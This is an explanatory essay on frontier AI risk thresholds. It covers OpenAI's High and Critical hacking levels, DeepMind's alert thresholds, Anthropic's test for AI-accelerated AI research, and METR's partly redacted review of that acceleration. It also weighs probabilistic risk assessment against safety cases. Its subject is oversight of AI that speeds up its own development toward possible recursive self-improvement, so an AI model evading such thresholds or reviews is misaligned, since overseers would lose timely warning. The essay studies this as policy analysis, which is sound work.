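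OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of ability, including biology and hacking. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called it the foundation of its approach. A model reaches the framework's High threshold if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and its Critical threshold if it could open unprecedented ones. A model that reaches High needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

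High therefore acts as a warning for Critical. OpenAI first treated a model as High in hacking in February 2026. About six months later, on August 7, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on tests from the previous few days and expert judgment. In February, OpenAI could not have worked out from the definitions of the two levels whether it had six months or two years.

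The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* places an alert threshold below each critical level of ability. The alert should come early enough that no model reaches the critical level before the next round of tests. In April 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro passed the alert threshold for hacking while still below the critical level, and Google DeepMind sped up its work on safeguards in response. The alert worked as a warning should, but this case does not show whether the threshold was in the right place.

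In November 2026, Anthropic added a different kind of margin, a waiting period before it uses a new model to improve the next one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), proposes making such a wait a legal requirement for AI companies. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90. The company will also delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

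| Company | Margin | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 to 2024 | Sixfold buffer | Effective compute |
| Anthropic, from November 2026 | Wait before a new model helps to build the next | Days |
| OpenAI | Gap between High and Critical | Levels of ability, described in words |
| Google DeepMind | Gap between the alert and the critical level | Time until the next tests |

The companies chose all of these margins by judgment. None calculated its margin from the errors in its earlier forecasts. OpenAI's proposal for common limits would add a margin in units of pretraining loss, but that margin does not have a number yet.

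### Anthropic's test for AI-accelerated research

One of Anthropic's thresholds does have a number. It concerns AI that speeds up AI research, which worries Anthropic because every other dangerous capability could then arrive very quickly. A model able to replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times their cost, would meet it. So would a doubling in the pace of AI progress, on two conditions:

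- Anthropic observes or expects overall ability to improve twice as fast as it otherwise would, and twice as fast as in the best sustained period before AI contributed much to the research. That period must cover at least three generations of models.
- Automation of research plausibly accounts for much of the doubling, so that progress seems likely to accelerate further if the trend continues.

Doubling the rate of progress here means making two years of progress in one. If training compute and the efficiency of training methods each normally triple in a year, effective compute grows 3 × 3 = 9 times. At double the rate, it grows 9 × 9 = 81 times.

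Anthropic acknowledges in its change log that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The February 2026 version referred to compressing two years of progress from the period 2018 to 2024 into one year. In April, Anthropic clarified that it meant progress in the models, not researchers' productivity. In July, it added that the threshold would not apply if AI were only making up for a slowdown from other causes.

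To look for a doubling, Anthropic can use its capability index. According to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, this index draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic plots the scores against time and fits two straight lines that meet at a chosen date, t₀:

score = c + s₁(t − t₀) before t₀

score = c + s₂(t − t₀) after t₀

The slopes s₁ and s₂ are the rates of progress before and after the break, and the ratio s₂/s₁ measures how much progress has sped up. A ratio of 2 would mean that the rate had doubled.

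The answer depends heavily on where the break is placed. For the jump to Mythos Preview, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives a ratio of 1.86, slightly below the threshold, with the break at Claude Opus 4.5, and 4.28 with the break one model later. Even with a fixed date, small errors matter, because a change of less than one point on the index between Opus 4.5 and Mythos Preview would move the ratio from 1.86 to 2.

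The requirement for a sustained baseline guards against comparing new progress with an unusually slow spell. But the policy sets no minimum length for the faster period. A slope measured over a short period is unreliable, and waiting for more data to improve the estimate delays the warning.

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI must speed up researchers far more than twofold before overall progress doubles, which also makes a doubling a late sign. In Anthropic's example, compute still only triples each year, so an 81-fold gain requires training methods to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years of normal improvement (3³) in one. Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. If labor and experiments matter equally, and the company has no extra compute for experiments, tripling the rate of improvement takes about 3² = 9 times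 as much labor.

Cotra's own range is 4 to 9 times. Faster research also uses up easy discoveries sooner, which raises the estimate to about 10 times after several months. Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speedup of about 12 times. The calculation rests on simple assumptions, and Cotra calls the result very uncertain. If it is roughly right, a company that waits for overall progress to double will already depend on AI for most of its research.

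### What METR found

In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 could not automate research, relying partly on a survey of its staff. METR (2026) found that the survey was weak evidence because the sample was small and the questions were coarse and poorly framed. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was very low, but mainly because of other evidence, such as its own tests of the model.

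METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and held about 15 interviews for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists the assessment's main estimates, which compare progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

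| Basis | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's index, main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index, alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The interval for the main analysis runs from well below 2 to well above it, so the index alone is not enough to tell whether progress has doubled. METR suggests that the figure across all developers may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

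Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that including unreleased models raised the estimate of acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9, so people outside the company would have found less acceleration. He also reports that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted an even smaller speedup for the year, of 1.15 to 1.3 times.

In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani (2026) report METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, although other factors probably contributed when it began in late 2025. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. The estimate applies to well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, and METR is unsure how well it applies to messier work. METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions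 on its own to the most important parts of training, though Anthropic's researchers saw early signs of such contributions.

### What the redactions hid

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company explained that this information could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its conclusions and a list of what it had to leave out:

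- important intermediate measurements
- estimates of progress in training methods
- details of possible bottlenecks and of Anthropic's forecasts

As a result, readers can examine the index but not METR's main reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal. It writes that much of the unpublished evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing everything would not have ended the argument, but it would have let other researchers test those interpretations.

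METR also could not check how Anthropic divides its compute between safety and capabilities, because Anthropic dropped that part of the review midway. METR took no payment, but disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without this conflict reviewed that person's work.

The review revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic's public risk report in August described the speedup as "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe,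 but thought they had plausibly crossed the threshold already.

Anthropic changed its position within days of METR's publication. Zinner (2026) compares the company's documents in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. In early November, Anthropic warned in its share prospectus that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 9, it wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not met the threshold. On November 10, the company told investors that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

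These statements are compatible, because the rule allows Anthropic to act on what it expects as well as what it observes. In that respect the threshold is a forecast, and it can give earlier warning than a test of a finished model. However, METR estimates that the faster progress had begun about a year earlier. Meeting the threshold obliges Anthropic to get an outside review of any risk report that covers such models and omits important information from its public version, but development can continue.

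### Estimating harm directly

Nuclear engineers use *probabilistic risk assessment* to estimate how much harm to expect, which a capability threshold does not specify. They list the events that could start an accident, trace what would have to fail next, and multiply the probabilities along each path. Suppose a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, and the containment building fails one time in 10. That path leads to a release of radioactive material about once in a million years. Engineers add the frequencies of all the paths to get the total risk.

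Wisakanto and colleagues (2025) adapt this method in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*. Assessors examine an AI system's abilities and the ways it could affect society, trace paths from each to possible harm, and rate the likelihood and severity of each path in broad bands. They also record their evidence and assumptions. This produces a more systematic list of dangers than a handful of tests would, but the probabilities still come mostly from the assessors' judgment.

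The most developed attempt to estimate risk numerically concerns hacking. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* combines records of past attacks with benchmark scores in nine models of different kinds of attack. Each model estimates the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed and how much damage each success does. Experts then judge how AI with a given benchmark score would change each estimate. The figures below are invented, but the calculation has the same structure.

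| Factor | Without AI help | With AI at a given benchmark score |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 100 | 120 |
| Attacks per group each year | 10 | 15 |
| Chance that an attack succeeds | 5% | 8% |
| Damage per successful attack | $200,000 | $250,000 |
| Expected damage each year | $10 million | $36 million |

No single change in this example is larger than 60%, but together they multiply the damage by 3.6.

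The modelers estimate an attack's chance of success by dividing the attack into steps, such as getting into a network and then moving through it. Small improvements at each step therefore compound.

Disagreement among experts compounds in the same way. Suppose each of the four estimates in the right-hand column is typically wrong by a factor of two, and the errors are independent. The total will typically be wrong by a factor of four, so $36 million could easily be $9 million or $144 million. If all four errors are in the same direction, the total is wrong by a factor of 16.

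The modelers deal with this by asking experts for ranges. A computer draws a random value for each factor from those ranges, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to produce a range for the total. The modelers also use a Delphi study, in which experts give estimates separately, see one another's reasoning and then revise their answers. This can clear up misunderstandings, but it can also make experts agree without making their estimates more accurate. For some estimates, the modelers used language models instead of experts. That is much cheaper, but a hundred experts simulated by one model may all make the same mistake.

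### The dispute over nuclear and aviation methods

*Safety Cases for Frontier AI* (Buhl and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI companies should adopt *safety cases*, a practice from aviation and nuclear power. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The developer must make the argument, and a regulator or other reviewer can look for gaps in it. Anthropic's current policy is close to this idea because it requires strong arguments.

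Some supporters would also borrow numerical targets. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung suggest stating directly how much risk is too much, for instance by setting a maximum increase in the chance that criminals use a model to cause a certain amount of damage. Aviation's target is that a failure that would destroy a large aircraft should happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours.

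Nobody could confirm that target by flying, because 95% confidence would require about three billion flight hours without such a failure. Engineers instead calculate the expected failure rate from the measured failure rates of individual parts. If two independent pumps each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Language models have no parts with known failure rates, and two copies of a model checking each other's work are far from independent.

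Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) make this objection more generally in *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy*. A probability can come from the frequency of similar past events or from a well-tested theory. They argue that neither exists for human extinction caused by AI, which leaves only personal judgment, whose accuracy nobody can check because the event is unique. The objection is weaker for hacking, since attacks are common enough for researchers to compare forecasts with later losses.

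Supporters can reply that early nuclear estimates were also unreliable, but the method still identified the right weakness. The Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first full assessment of this kind, put the chance of a core meltdown at about 1 in 20,000 for each reactor each year. A review panel concluded in 1978 that the study had greatly understated its uncertainty. But the study also found that small leaks and human error contributed more to the risk than the large pipe breaks regulators had concentrated on. In 1979, a stuck valve that leaked coolant and operator mistakes led to the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island.

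Critics can answer that the study's engineers at least had failure records for pumps and valves, and knew how a reactor core heats up when it loses water. They also had no opponent, whereas attackers will look for ways around an AI model's safeguards, so the chance that a safeguard fails changes over time.

Safety cases without numbers also have critics. Leveson (2011), an engineer who studies accidents, warns in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to find evidence that it is. A British military Nimrod aircraft had a safety case when it caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. The official inquiry found that the people who prepared the case had assumed the aircraft was safe and had missed the danger that caused the fire. Defenders respond that safety cases therefore need independent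 reviewers with the power to reject them.

The two sides disagree less about what to do now than about how useful risk estimates are. Koessler and colleagues accept that estimates of AI risk are not yet reliable enough to base release decisions on. They would use risk targets to help choose capability thresholds, and base decisions mainly on those thresholds. Narayanan and Kapoor would set extinction probabilities aside altogether and have governments choose policies that make sense across a wide range of estimates.
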